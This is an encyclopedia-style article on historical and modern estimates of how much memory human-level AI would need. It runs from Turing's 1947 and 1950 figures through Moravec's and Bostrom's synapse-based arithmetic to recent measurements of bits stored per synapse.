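# Estimates of the memory needed for human-level artificial intelligence

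## What a memory estimate measures

Estimates of the memory needed for human-level artificial intelligence (AI) are attempts to work out how much information a computer would have to hold to do what a human mind does. People have made such estimates since 1947. The smallest is about 16 megabytes, and the largest are 100 terabytes or more, which is several million times as much.

Human-level AI here means a system that matches people across intellectual work, not just at one game or trade. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith 2020), a study for the foundation then called Open Philanthropy, lists sample tasks that suggest the standard. They include reading a description of a complex software problem and writing working code within an hour, and reviewing a randomly chosen submission to the journal *Nature* within a week, about as well as an average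 reviewer would. The system is judged only by its inputs and outputs, so whether it is conscious is a separate question.

The figures matter because memory costs money and large amounts of it can be tracked. If a human-level system needs a building full of hardware, few organisations can run one and governments can keep a list of them, which they couldn't do if a home computer were enough. Forecasters such as Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil have also guessed at dates by asking when computer hardware would equal the brain. As Carlsmith notes, the basic objection to reasoning from hardware alone is that somebody still has to create the software. The estimates also mostly concern running a finished system. Training one, which means adjusting its internal numbers over a great many examples, takes much more computation. Carlsmith cites an image classifier that took about a billion times as much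 arithmetic to train as it uses to label one picture.

### Bits, bytes and powers of ten

A bit is one yes-or-no choice. A byte is eight bits, enough to specify one of 256 possibilities, such as a letter or a punctuation mark. Authors in this field use both units, and mistaking one for the other causes an error of a factor of eight.

Each larger unit is a thousand times the one before it. According to Popular Science's *The Human Brain Could Store 10 Times More Memories Than Previously Thought*, a petabyte of music in the MP3 format would play for 2,000 years.

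| Unit | Bytes | Playing time as MP3 music |
|---|---|---|
| Megabyte | 1 million (10^6) | about a minute |
| Gigabyte | 1 billion (10^9) | about 17 hours |
| Terabyte | 1 trillion (10^12) | about two years |
| Petabyte | 1,000 trillion (10^15) | about 2,000 years |

(Some engineers multiply by 1,024 at each step instead of 1,000. That makes a petabyte about 13% bigger, and no estimate of a mind's memory is precise enough for 13% to matter.)

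An order of magnitude is a factor of ten. An order-of-magnitude estimate is accurate only to the nearest power of ten, so "about 10^13 bytes" means something closer to ten terabytes than to one or a hundred. When researchers at the Salk Institute in California published a new figure for the brain's memory capacity, Scientific American's *New Estimate Boosts the Human Brain's Memory Capacity 10-Fold* described it as an order of magnitude above earlier ones. A tenfold revision is small compared with the full range of estimates, which spans nearly seven orders of magnitude, though it would be a major change in most subjects.

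A linear scale is poorly suited to a range that wide. On a metre-long ruler running from zero to 100 terabytes, one terabyte is a centimetre from the start, one gigabyte is a hundredth of a millimetre, and 16 megabytes is so close to zero that an ordinary microscope could not separate the two. A logarithmic scale gives every tenfold step the same length, so a metre running from 10 megabytes to 100 terabytes has seven equal divisions of about 14 centimetres, and every estimate has a visible position.

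The logarithmic scale makes the estimates easier to read, but the better reason to use it is that most of them come from multiplying uncertain quantities, such as the number of synapses (the connections between nerve cells) and the bytes in each, so an error in one factor multiplies the answer. The scale also changes the midpoint between two estimates. Halfway between ten gigabytes and ten terabytes is about 300 gigabytes on a logarithmic scale and about five terabytes on an ordinary one, which is much closer to the larger estimate in proportional terms.

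### RAM, storage and bandwidth

"Memory" covers two kinds of hardware. *Costs of human-level hardware*, by the AI forecasting research group AI Impacts, separates primary memory, which a program uses constantly, from secondary memory, which is slower to reach but holds more. Primary memory is RAM, including the RAM on a graphics card, and secondary memory, or storage, is the disk. A program is normally stored on the disk until someone starts it, when the computer copies it into RAM. The processor then fetches numbers from RAM, works on them and writes the results back.

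The brain figure that AI Impacts prices is for storage, which is cheaper than RAM. It can't be taken as the RAM a machine needs, because the same program can take up very different amounts of storage and RAM. A computer engineer made this point in the discussion under Byrnes's *Thoughts on hardware compute requirements for AGI* (2023), where AGI (artificial general intelligence) means roughly the same thing as human-level AI. For example, a routine that processes every patch of an image at the same moment needs only one copy on disk, but each of the processors working in parallel needs its own copy in RAM. A program can also need less RAM than storage. If it seldom uses most of its data, it could leave the bulk on disk and load pieces as needed, provided the delay is acceptable.

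Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes that a processor can read from RAM in a second. The V100, the graphics processor that Carlsmith used for comparison in 2020, holds about 30 gigabytes and can read about a terabyte a second, so it can read its entire memory about thirty times a second. A program that filled this memory and had to read all of it before each step could therefore take about thirty steps a second. With ten terabytes to read at the same rate, each step would take ten seconds, which is far too slow for conversation. In practice, engineers would spread so large a program over hundreds of processors, each reading its own share. The links between processors would then also limit the program's speed, because on the V100 they carry about a third as many bytes per second as the chip's own memory does.

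Carlsmith's report estimates only processing speed, which he counts in FLOP/s, the number of simple arithmetic operations a machine performs in a second. He names memory and bandwidth as further constraints on a real machine, and in a shorter companion piece, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (2020), he calls his focus narrow. Memory and bandwidth matter because even fast arithmetic units sit idle without the right numbers to work on.

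Carlsmith gives a case in which memory ran out first. Eugene Izhikevich ran a large brain simulation but did not have room to store the strengths of all its synapses, which would have taken 10,000 terabytes. His program instead regenerated the simulated anatomy at every time step. A designer can sometimes save memory by doing more computation, or save computation by using more memory. This is one reason to be wary of any memory figure given without a speed.

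### Capacity and information content

Capacity is the most information that a brain or machine could hold. Information content is the amount it has learned, measured after the best possible compression. A disk with a capacity of one terabyte that stores only a short letter has an information content of a few kilobytes.

It is easier to confuse capacity with contents in a neural network than on a disk. A network's parameters are the adjustable numbers that it learns in training, and 100 billion of them at two bytes each fill 200 gigabytes. Suppose developers give a network of this size random starting values, as is usual, and then train it on one word. The file still takes up 200 gigabytes, and an ordinary compression program would hardly shrink it, because random-looking numbers have no pattern it can exploit. By most outward signs the network is full, although it has learned only one word.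 Anyone who had that word, the training program and the short recipe that generated the starting values could rebuild the entire file.

A brain is harder still to measure because nobody can read its contents directly. Counting its parts gives something like a capacity. Testing what a person remembers gives something closer to information content, but only for the things the test covers. Two estimates can therefore differ a thousandfold without contradicting each other. One reader of Byrnes's post wrote that their own estimate was of capacity while Byrnes's was of stored information, so the numbers did not necessarily disagree.

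That reader still thought capacity the more relevant number, because of an intuition that spare room helps a system learn even when the finished knowledge would fit in less. The definitions alone can't settle whether this is right. If it is, a machine with only enough memory for the information content will have no room to learn. If it is wrong, or applies only during training, capacity overstates the need, perhaps by a lot.

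### Enough, least and first

Even when the units and the kind of memory are fixed, people often use a single figure to answer three different questions: how much a brain holds, how little memory a program equal to a brain would need, and how much the first such program will need.

Carlsmith uses an analogy to distinguish how much the brain stores from the least memory a program would need. Someone wants to build a bridge across the local river and wonders whether they have enough bricks. Only one such bridge exists, so they count its bricks and find 100,000. They now know that 100,000 bricks are enough, but not how many fewer would do, because they have studied one example and have not worked out the limits of efficient bridge-building. Similarly, a sound measurement of the brain's memory shows that a certain amount is enough, given the right software, but doesn't establish the minimum.

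He thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to match the brain, and puts less than a 10% chance on a machine needing more than 10^21 FLOP/s. Neither number is an estimate of the minimum. He also observes that it is generally easier to show that some amount is enough than to show that a machine strictly requires it. This is also true of memory.

Paul Christiano, one of the foundation's technical advisers, whom Carlsmith consulted, expected that for at least some tasks the brain's methods are close to as efficient as possible and use most of its resources. In that case, the gap between what the brain has and the minimum needed would be small, and measuring the brain would tell us a good deal about that minimum. Carlsmith reports this view but did not investigate it, and it was about processing, so it may not hold for memory.

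The second part of the analogy matters more for memory. Suppose the old bridge is steel and someone asks how many bricks it is equivalent to. Carlsmith thinks the question is ill-posed until the person asking says what they want to know. Similarly, a synapse has no fixed equivalent in bytes, because the number depends on how faithful the copy has to be. A machine that tracked every molecule in the brain would need vastly more memory than one that kept only the strength of each connection. A machine that kept only the broad division of labour between the two hemispheres, and did everything else in its own way, might need far less than either. Carlsmith looked for a principled way to decide how faithful the copy must be and did not find one.

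Estimating the memory that the first human-level program will need also means considering which programs engineers can find, not just which could exist. Carlsmith treats this as a separate set of requirements, which he calls findability constraints, and his examples include the first such systems that people will create. A machine can be capable of running a program for decades before anyone knows how to write it. The first version might need much more memory than a brain if its makers use size to make up for what they don't understand. It might also need less, since a program doesn't need a sense of smell and can use one routine for many jobs.

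Suppose *B* is the memory needed to store what a brain holds, *L* is the memory needed by the leanest human-level program, and *F* is the memory needed by the first one. By definition, *L* ≤ *F*. Also, *L* ≤ *B* if a machine with everything the brain holds, and suitable software, could do what the brain does. *F* could be larger or smaller than *B*. Most published figures estimate *B* or some part of it. However, *F* is the relevant quantity for predicting when human-level AI will arrive. For hardware controls, the relevant quantity is *F* at first and later something closer to *L*, as programmers learn to do the same work in less memory. Using *B* to estimate *L* or *F* requires an extra assumption, which authors do not always notice they have made.

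Carlsmith listed the brain's memory as a project for others, and asked in particular for methods that go beyond counting synapses. Most existing estimates use one of three methods. The first is to judge how much memory the task requires, much as a programmer would before starting a job. The second is to count the brain's synapses and assign each a number of bytes, as *Information storage in the brain* by AI Impacts does. The third is to measure how much people retain from what they read, see and hear, and scale that up to a lifetime.

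## The view that a small memory is enough: Turing and his successors

Judging what the task requires is the oldest of the three methods, and it gives the smallest figures. A programmer writing a payroll system estimates the memory it needs from the number of employees and what the program must record about each one, not from the size of the payroll clerk's brain. People who favour a small figure for human-level AI reason similarly. They think a machine needs only part of what a brain stores, and that a short program can work out many things the machine would otherwise have to keep in memory.

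### Turing's lecture of 1947

The British mathematician Alan Turing gave his first figure on 20 February 1947, in a lecture to the London Mathematical Society. His typescript, *Lecture to L.M.S. Feb. 20 1947*, is in the Turing archive at King's College, Cambridge, and the text is also in *The Essential Turing* (2004), edited by Jack Copeland.

The lecture was about the Automatic Computing Engine, or ACE, which Turing was designing at the National Physical Laboratory in London. He planned to build its main memory from 200 tubes of mercury, each five feet long. A crystal at one end of each tube would turn electrical pulses into sound waves, and a crystal at the other end would turn the waves back into pulses. A circuit would then feed the pulses in again, keeping the information circulating until the machine needed it. Each tube would hold 1,024 binary digits, or bits, for a total of about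 200,000 bits, or 25 kilobytes. Turing thought this was probably comparable with the memory of a minnow.

Turing estimated the human brain's memory capacity at about ten thousand million binary digits (10^10 bits, or 1.25 gigabytes), which is 50,000 times the capacity of the ACE. Storing that much would have taken about ten million tubes of mercury.

Turing did not show how he reached his estimate of the brain's memory, but he gave a reason why a machine might need less. He thought the brain probably used most of its memory for visual impressions and other "comparatively wasteful" purposes. He hoped to make real progress with a few million digits (several hundred kilobytes), especially in a limited field such as chess. He wanted a machine that could learn from experience, and he thought it might do so by altering its own instructions.

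In the same lecture, Turing called memory a more fundamental requirement than speed, because a machine with little memory can do only trivial things however fast it runs. His figures look small today because memory has become much cheaper, but in 1947 even a few million digits was more than ten times what the ACE would have had.

### The 1950 paper

Three years later, in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) described the imitation game, now usually called the Turing test. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Turing predicted that in about fifty years a computer with about 10^9 bits (125 megabytes) of storage would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of choosing correctly after five minutes.

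This is a much lower standard than human-level AI. An interrogator who guessed at random would be right half the time, so the machine can still pass if interrogators identify it fairly often. The conversation also lasts only five minutes, which is too short for anyone to ask the machine to debug a large program or review a scientific paper.

Turing defined storage capacity as the base-two logarithm of the number of states a machine can be in, so a machine with 2^*n* possible states has a capacity of *n* bits. By this measure the computer then running at Manchester had a capacity of about 165,000 bits, and Turing was asking for roughly 6,000 times as much.

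Turing gave his reasons in a few sentences near the end of the paper. He wrote that estimates of the brain's capacity ran from 10^10 to 10^15 bits and that he preferred the lower values, but he didn't say who had made the estimates or why he preferred the lower ones. He believed that the higher types of thinking used only a very small fraction of this capacity and that most of the rest probably held visual impressions. He would therefore be surprised if the game required more than 10^9 bits, "at any rate against a blind man". A blind opponent could not be expected to describe what things look like, so the machine would not need a store of pictures to match him. Turing added in a note that the 11th edition of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* came to 2 × 10^9 bits.

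| Turing's figure for | Bits | Bytes |
|---|---|---|
| The ACE, as planned in 1947 | 200,000 | 25 kilobytes |
| Real progress in a limited field (1947) | a few million | several hundred kilobytes |
| A store practicable with the techniques of 1950 | 10^7 | 1.25 megabytes |
| The imitation game (1950) | 10^9 | 125 megabytes |
| The *Encyclopaedia Britannica* | 2 × 10^9 | 250 megabytes |
| The brain (1947) | 10^10 | 1.25 gigabytes |
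| The brain, range of estimates (1950) | 10^10 to 10^15 | 1.25 gigabytes to 125 terabytes |

A memory of 10^9 bits is a tenth of the brain's capacity if the brain holds 10^10 bits, and a millionth if it holds 10^15. A tenth is hardly a very small fraction, but Turing may have thought the game needed much less than 10^9, since he offered that number in this passage as the most he would expect it to need.

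The encyclopaedia is the only part of the argument that readers can check against something they know. At one byte per character, 250 megabytes is 250 million characters, far more text than anybody knows by heart. Half of that sounds generous for a short conversation. But an encyclopaedia leaves out what every reader is expected to know already, such as that a cup falls if you let go of it, or that people are annoyed when you arrive late. A machine would need this knowledge too, and nobody can estimate how much of it there is from the size of the *Britannica*.

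Human-level intelligence might need only a small memory, because a program can infer facts instead of storing them. In his commentary in *The Essential Turing*, Copeland gives an example from Cyc, a system that Douglas Lenat built to reason with common sense. Given the statement that Garcia is finishing a marathon, Cyc can use general facts to conclude that Garcia is wet: running a marathon takes high exertion, people sweat at high exertion, and something that sweats is wet. Nobody had to enter the fact that marathon runners get wet, and the same general facts would also apply to tennis players and furniture removers.

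Turing also demonstrated that complicated behaviour does not require much memory, using a program for the Manchester computer that needed only 1,000 units of storage. Given any sixteen-figure number, the program returned another within two seconds, and Turing defied anyone to predict the next output from the earlier ones. This is a good argument against inferring a large memory from behaviour that is hard to predict. It is weaker evidence about conversation, where replies also have to be factually correct.

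### Sixty programmers for fifty years

Turing then worked out how long it would take to write the program by hand. He produced about a thousand digits of program a day, so he reckoned that about sixty people, working steadily for fifty years, might finish the job if nothing went into the wastepaper basket. With work on every day of the year, the sum is:

60 people × 50 years × 365 days × 1,000 digits ≈ 1.1 × 10^9 digits

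With 300 working days a year it comes to 9 × 10^8, which is equally close to the target.

Turing's estimate of the labour required does not independently support his guess of 10^9 digits, because it starts from that guess. He divided 10^9 digits by his own output over fifty years and got sixty people. His working speed has no bearing on how much a mind has to know, and if he had assumed 10^10 digits, the same calculation would have given six hundred people.

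Turing also did not say whether his thousand digits a day were binary or decimal. A decimal digit carries about 3.3 bits, so if he meant decimal digits, fewer than twenty people would have been enough.

The sum did show that writing the program by hand was a bad plan, and Turing said that a faster method seemed desirable. He suggested writing a program to simulate a child's mind and then educating it. He supposed that a child's brain is like a new notebook, with rather little mechanism and lots of blank sheets. This approach would save the programmers a great deal of work but not necessarily any memory, because the machine would still need somewhere to store what it learns. So the size of a learning program before it has learned anything is poor evidence of how much memory it will need once educated.

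By 2000 an ordinary home computer could have 125 megabytes (10^9 bits) of RAM, but no program played the imitation game as well as Turing had predicted. This does not prove that 10^9 bits was too few, since programmers may simply not have known how to write the program. Language models have since passed versions of the game, using far more memory.

### McCarthy and Moravec on the missing ingredient

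John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, believed for half a century that the field was missing ideas. In their proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, he and his co-authors accepted that existing computers might have too little speed and memory to simulate many of the brain's higher functions. But they thought the bigger obstacle was that nobody could write programs that took full advantage of those computers.

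McCarthy was more confident late in his career. In *What is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007), he gave his opinion that the computers of thirty years earlier had been fast enough "if only we knew how to program them". That remark was about speed, but he also wrote that computer programs had plenty of both speed and memory. He did not say how many bytes would be enough. His view supports a small figure only in that it puts the requirement within the capacity of machines that researchers already had.

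McCarthy's reason was that designers can put into a program only the intellectual mechanisms they understand well enough. He thought this explained why some programs had abilities that children don't normally develop until their teens, while some abilities of two-year-olds were missing from every program. In his view, chess programs used huge amounts of computation to make up for a lack of understanding, and once people understood the game better, they would be able to write equally strong programs that computed far less.

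McCarthy turned this into a general rule that whenever people do better than computers at some task, or computers need a lot of computation to do as well as people, the designers must lack understanding. No result could count against this rule, because if a task really did need a large machine, McCarthy would take the machine's size as a sign of the designers' ignorance.

Chess gives some support to the idea that intellectual work can need less than it seems to. Paul Christiano, whom Byrnes quotes, observed in 2018 that a program far smaller than an insect's brain can play chess much better than a person. In a rough check of the comparison, Byrnes thought that a neural network with fewer than 50 million parameters could play at that level, whereas a honey bee has perhaps a billion synapses. At two bytes per parameter, the network would fit in 100 megabytes.

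A program can play superb chess and do nothing else. Early researchers expected chess to be more revealing. Open Philanthropy (2016) quotes a history of the field in which the young researchers of the 1950s and 1960s believed that whoever understood great chess playing would have reached the core of human intellectual behaviour. The small size of a chess program shows that people can badly overestimate what one task requires, but it isn't an estimate of the memory needed for other tasks.

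Hans Moravec, McCarthy's student at Stanford, came to the opposite conclusion by working on vision. In the early 1970s he was writing programs for simple stereoscopic vision, which judges distance by comparing two views of a scene. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalled that it soon became obvious the laboratory's mainframe was far too weak to do even this in real time. McCarthy, he remembered, used to joke that the field needed two Newtons and three Einsteins, but Moravec decided that it needed enormously more memory and speed. His later estimate of the brain's memory is among the largest.

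In a reply to a critic, Moravec (1998) partly blamed the orthodoxy for AI researchers' lack of powerful computers, since McCarthy and others had taught generations of students that they didn't need them. He considered this a minor reason and money the major one, because all the millions spent on AI over several decades would not have bought one serious supercomputer.

The machines available for AI and robotics stayed at about a million instructions a second for decades, a level that Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, compared to the brainpower of an insect. In the 1990s they sped up about a hundredfold, and robots began to do things that had been out of reach, such as driving long distances fast. Moravec would have expected this, but it isn't conclusive, because researchers also had twenty more years to improve their programs, and the change he described was in speed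 rather than memory.

Moravec's evidence also comes from vision, which Turing had set aside. Turing thought that pictures took up most of the brain's memory, and he specified a blind opponent so that the machine could do without them. Moravec found that vision needed more computing power than the computers of his day had, so he and Turing could both be right. Moravec's experience is a strong reason to think that hardware held back robots and other machines that have to see, and it makes McCarthy's claim hard to accept for AI as a whole. It is much weaker evidence of how much memory a machine needs to hold a typed conversation.

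### A 286 and a home computer from 1995

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on the dangers of advanced AI, has made the most extreme claims for small hardware. Byrnes's *Thoughts on hardware compute requirements for AGI* quotes them from a conversation with Richard Ngo about how much more existing machines could do with better algorithms. Yudkowsky thought a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any person) could probably run human-equivalent intelligence at human speed on a 286, an Intel chip from 1982, possibly with poorer fine motor control. He also said he wouldn't be surprised if human ingenuity eventually levelled off at human-level AI on a home computer from 1995, though he didn't know whether getting close would take more like a hundred years or a thousand.

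The 286 claim is about *L*, the memory needed by the leanest possible program. The 1995 claim is about how close human programmers could get to *L* with centuries of practice. Neither is about *F*, the memory that the first human-level program will need, so the much larger size of today's programs doesn't count against them. This also makes the claims very hard to test. Byrnes wrote that he knew of no written justification for them.

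Byrnes objects to the 286 mainly because it can address only 16 megabytes of RAM. Even a superintelligent programmer cannot fit more information than that into that memory, and Byrnes has a hunch that the world is too complicated for so little stored knowledge to support human-equivalent behaviour. Sixteen megabytes is about 128 million bits, roughly an eighth of what Turing allowed for five minutes of typed conversation and a sixteenth of his estimate for the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*.

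The machine could instead work things out when it needs them, as Cyc worked out that Garcia was wet. A designer can trade memory for computing time. At one extreme, Claude Shannon and McCarthy pointed out in 1956 that a machine could, in principle, pass Turing's test with a table of ready-made replies to everything an interrogator might type. It would do almost no computation, but the table would be absurdly large. If the interrogator types 1,000 characters in five minutes, using an alphabet of 30 symbols, there are 30^1,000, or about 10^1,477, possible messages.

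The mathematician Max Newman described the other extreme in a discussion with Turing in 1952. He said that a program that found the best move in chess by analysing every possible variation would take only an hour or two to write. The program would be short, but it would take thousands of millions of years to run. Turing replied that he thought this question of time would involve all the real technical difficulty.

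Byrnes thinks a 286 is probably too slow to make up for its small memory in this way. However fast it is, a machine can recompute only what follows from information it already has. It cannot deduce the French word for bread or the name of the street outside, so facts like these have to be in memory or somewhere the machine can look them up.

A 286 could look up facts on a disk, which is slower than RAM but isn't subject to the 16-megabyte limit. This weakens the objection that the machine couldn't hold enough knowledge and makes it depend more on speed. Disk storage matters even more for the 1995 claim, because a typical home computer of that year had no more RAM than a 286 could address, but it had a much faster processor and a disk of several hundred megabytes, more than the whole of Turing's *Britannica*.

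Another commenter, whom Byrnes cites, objected to the 286 on speed alone. To process video in real time, a machine must do at least a few operations on every pixel of every frame, which is more operations per second than the chip has clock cycles. Byrnes found this plausible. The objection would rule out a 286 that could see as people do, but not one that only had to read and write.

He didn't pursue the argument about the 1995 computer because he thought the answer would make no practical difference. He was more interested in whether a modern gaming PC would be enough, since human-level AI that ran on one would already be very hard to control, even if it couldn't run on anything older. Yudkowsky's claims therefore have no published argument behind them, and Byrnes's reply to the 286 claim depends on a hunch about how much a capable mind has to know. Turing's figure of 10^9 bits depends on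 a guess about the same quantity, but for a much easier task.

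## The view that memory must match the brain's synapses

People who count synapses avoid having to guess how much a capable mind needs to know. They start from the brain, which certainly has human-level intelligence, and need only one multiplication:

memory = number of synapses × bits per synapse

The idea that memories lie in the synapses between nerve cells, or neurons, dates back to the anatomist Santiago Ramón y Cajal in 1894, according to *Synaptic Information Storage Capacity Measured With Information Theory* (Samavat, Bartol and colleagues, 2024). Neuroscientists have since found that experience strengthens and weakens synapses, and that strong synapses are physically larger than weak ones. Genes could not specify all these strengths in advance, because the human genome holds only a few billion bits and the brain has roughly 100 trillion synapses. The rest must come from growth, chance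 and experience.

The product is an estimate of *B*, the amount of memory a brain holds. Whether a machine needs as much depends on how much of the brain's capacity is redundant or unused.

### Moravec's figure and his cross-check

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, took the number of synapses as 100 trillion. A synapse can be in a number of distinguishable states, he wrote, "lets say one byte's worth", which would be 256 states. So:

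10^14 synapses × 1 byte = 10^14 bytes = 100 million megabytes, or 100 terabytes

He gave no further reason for choosing a byte, but he did have a cross-check, which started from the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. About a million nerve fibres leave the retina, each signalling an edge or a movement in its own patch of the image, and the retina seems to process about ten images a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement. Matching the retina would therefore take:

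1 million detections × 100 instructions × 10 images a second = 1 billion instructions a second

Moravec estimated that matching the retina would take 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). The brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina, so he put the whole brain at 100 million MIPS. Computers from the first electronic machines to the supercomputers of 1998 had roughly one megabyte of memory for each MIPS. At that ratio, a computer with 100 million MIPS would have 100 million megabytes of memory, the same amount he estimated from the brain's synapses.

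Such close agreement between round numbers deserves some suspicion, partly because it depends on scaling by volume. Moravec gives the retina 100 million neurons and the brain 100 billion, so by number of neurons the brain is only 1,000 times as large, and the cross-check would give one terabyte. Volume may well be the better measure, since neurons in the retina are packed tightly and presumably have fewer connections each.

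The ratio of memory to speed is a bigger problem. Moravec attributed it to computer buyers, who decide whether to spend their next dollar on speed or memory. A machine with one megabyte per MIPS takes about a second to run through its memory, which he called a nice human interval. His example was the early Apple Macintosh, which stayed at half a MIPS while its memory grew. With an eighth of a megabyte it seemed very fast but could run only small programs, and with four megabytes it was intolerably slow.

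Moravec thought the ratio of memory to speed that computer buyers choose could confirm an estimate of the brain's memory, because people configure computers to work at human speed. But that ratio is evidence of how long people are willing to wait, and buyers with ten times as many synapses and the same patience would have chosen the same one. The ratio also varies widely. The Macintoshes in his example ranged from a quarter of a megabyte per MIPS to eight, which would put the brain anywhere from 25 to 800 terabytes. He mentioned other exceptions, such as video processors, which have many MIPS for each megabyte.

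The ratio does not hold for newer hardware either. The V100 graphics processor has 30 gigabytes of memory and does more than ten trillion operations a second, so it has at most 0.003 bytes for each operation per second, compared with one byte under Moravec's ratio. If we treat its operations as roughly equivalent to his instructions, a machine with the V100's ratio of memory to speed and the speed of Moravec's brain would have no more than 300 gigabytes. The cross-check therefore adds very little support for the 100-terabyte estimate, which depends on the synapse count and the assumed one byte per synapse.

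Moravec's speed and memory estimates also describe different programs. His speed estimate is based on only 1,000 instructions a second for each neuron, which he said was probably too few to simulate an actual neuron. He assumed very efficient programs that imitate groups of a thousand neurons at a time. Such a program might not need a separate byte for every synapse, but his memory estimate includes one for each.

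### Whether memory is harder to supply than speed

The philosopher Nick Bostrom noticed this mismatch but thought it made little difference. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), he estimated that simulating every neuron would take about 10^17 operations a second, assuming 10^11 neurons, 5,000 synapses per neuron, 100 signals a second per synapse and five bits per signal. He thought a synapse probably stored less than 100 bytes, and that one byte was more reasonable. At one byte per synapse, the total memory is 5 × 10^14 bytes, or 500 terabytes.

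Like Moravec, Bostrom assumed that computers would continue to have about one byte of memory for each operation per second. A machine fast enough to simulate the brain would then have 10^17 bytes, 200 times what it needed. If programmers found Moravec's shortcut, which reduced the speed required a thousandfold, memory might seem the harder requirement, but Bostrom expected the same shortcut to reduce the memory required at least tenfold. He concluded that memory was almost certainly not significantly harder to supply than speed, and that forecasters could concentrate on speed.

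This was a sensible argument in 1998, but it depends on the same ratio. Ten thousand V100s would be more than fast enough for Bostrom's 10^17 operations a second, but they hold about 300 terabytes in total, less than the 500 he needed. With Moravec's shortcut the shortage is worse. Ten V100s would be fast enough but would hold 300 gigabytes, while the memory requirement is 50 terabytes even after a tenfold cut. Memory can easily be the tighter constraint on such hardware, so a forecaster who considers only speed could expect a suitable machine too early.

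### AI Impacts and the journalist's summary

AI Impacts estimates that the brain stores 10 to 100 terabytes. Its source is a 2012 article by the journalist Forrest Wickman, who wrote that most computational neuroscientists' estimates fell in this range, though guesses ranged from one terabyte to 2.5 petabytes. Wickman explained the arithmetic as 100 billion neurons, times about 1,000 connections per neuron, times about one byte per connection. Moravec made the same calculation and also assumed one byte per connection, so neither estimate independently supports the other.

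AI Impacts puts the number of synapses in the brain at 1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14. At one byte each, they would store 180 to 320 terabytes, which is above the 10 to 100 terabytes that AI Impacts recommends. It kept the lower range because that was reportedly the common view, and because it was unclear from Wickman's article whether the experts disagreed about the number of synapses or about how much each one stores. Without that information, nobody can correct the range, but it is also hard to see why the range should outweigh a direct count. It is best treated as a report of what some experts believed in 2012.

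The page also notes that some synapses may store nothing and that synapses may not be independent of one another. A commenter there illustrated why a synapse's function matters with a hypothetical synapse that has 256 possible states but uses them only to keep its own response from becoming too strong. Those states are equivalent to one byte, but a person could not use them to store another digit of pi.

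### Measuring the bits in a synapse

For a long time, nobody had a good measurement to replace the assumed byte. Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015), in *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, derived one from the shapes of synapses in a rat's hippocampus, a part of the brain that helps form new memories. Many synapses there sit on spines, tiny knobs on a neuron's receiving branches, and the size of a spine's head is closely related to the strength of its synapse.

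Size alone does not show how much information a synapse stores. If two spines differ in size by 5%, the brain might have set them to different strengths, or it might have set them to the same strength imprecisely. The team needed synapses that ought to be identical, and found them where one axon (the fibre that carries a neuron's signals out) had made two contacts with the same branch of another neuron. The two synapses have received the same signals and shared the same surroundings, so any difference between them measures the brain's imprecision.

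They used electron microscope images to reconstruct a block of tissue 6 × 6 × 5 thousandths of a millimetre in size. It contained 287 complete spines and ten suitable pairs, and tissue from two other rats provided seven more pairs. The two heads in a pair were nearly the same size, with a typical coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) of 0.083. Spines that shared an axon but sat on different branches were no more alike than spines picked at random.

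Across the whole sample, the largest spine head had about 60 times the volume of the smallest. The team worked out how many separate sizes would fit into that range if an ideal observer, shown one spine, could tell which of two neighbouring sizes it belonged to 69% of the time. At that standard each size is about 17% larger than the one below, and:

number of sizes = log 60 ÷ log 1.17 ≈ 26

Since 2^4.7 is about 26, a synapse would store 4.7 bits. A stricter standard of 76% gave 23 sizes and 4.5 bits.

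An accuracy of 69% is common in experiments on perception, but it is low for a memory. Engineers would not credit a chip with its full nominal capacity if it misread nearly a third of its cells. However, errors in measuring the spines may have made the pairs look less alike than they are, and the team regarded 26 as a minimum. Reading a synapse's strength also takes time, because synapses often fail to pass a signal on. Bartol and colleagues calculated that a synapse that responds to one signal in ten would have to average over about 1,300 signals to reach the observed precision, which takes nearly 22 minutes at one signal a second.

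Samavat and colleagues, from the same group, reanalyzed the original block of tissue with a different method. They sorted 288 spine heads by size and grouped them from the smallest up, starting a new group whenever the variation from the current group's smallest head exceeded that of a typical matched pair. This gave 24 sizes, with a standard error of 5.4. If all 24 were equally common, a synapse would store 4.59 bits. Some were more common than others, which reduced the figure to 4.1 bits, equivalent to 17 equally common sizes.

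The new method is less sensitive to unusual spines. When the team added one very large spine from an older dataset, the earlier method's count rose from 26 sizes to 39, while the new method's rose only from 24 to 25. But Samavat and colleagues put the typical variation within a pair at 0.12, compared with 0.083 in the 2015 study. Much of the difference probably comes from the formula, because the usual correction for small samples multiplies the standard deviation of two measurements by 1.41, which would raise 0.083 to 0.117. Using 0.12 in the 2015 calculation gives about 19 sizes, or 4.2 bits. The two studies agree well, but they share most of their data, and the second used only ten pairs.

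### The petabyte in the newspapers

News of the 2015 study came with a much larger number. Scientific American reported that the brain's capacity may be around a quadrillion bytes, which is a petabyte, and in the same article gave the brain some 100 trillion connections. Those connections at 4.7 bits each come to:

10^14 × 4.7 ÷ 8 ≈ 5.9 × 10^13 bytes, or about 59 terabytes

At 4.7 bits per synapse, 100 trillion synapses hold about 59 terabytes, a seventeenth of a petabyte. Even the highest synapse count from AI Impacts gives only 188 terabytes. For 100 trillion synapses to hold a petabyte, each would have to store 80 bits. The petabyte figure may come from confusing bits with bytes, since 100 trillion synapses hold about half a quadrillion *bits*.

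The claim of a tenfold increase has a similar problem. According to the magazine, scientists had previously recognised only three sizes of synapse, and 26 is nearly nine times as many. But information grows with the logarithm of the number of sizes, so it increases threefold, from 1.6 bits to 4.7. The Salk Institute's *Memory capacity of brain is 10 times more than previously thought* says the earlier assumption was one to two bits, which would make the increase about two to five times.

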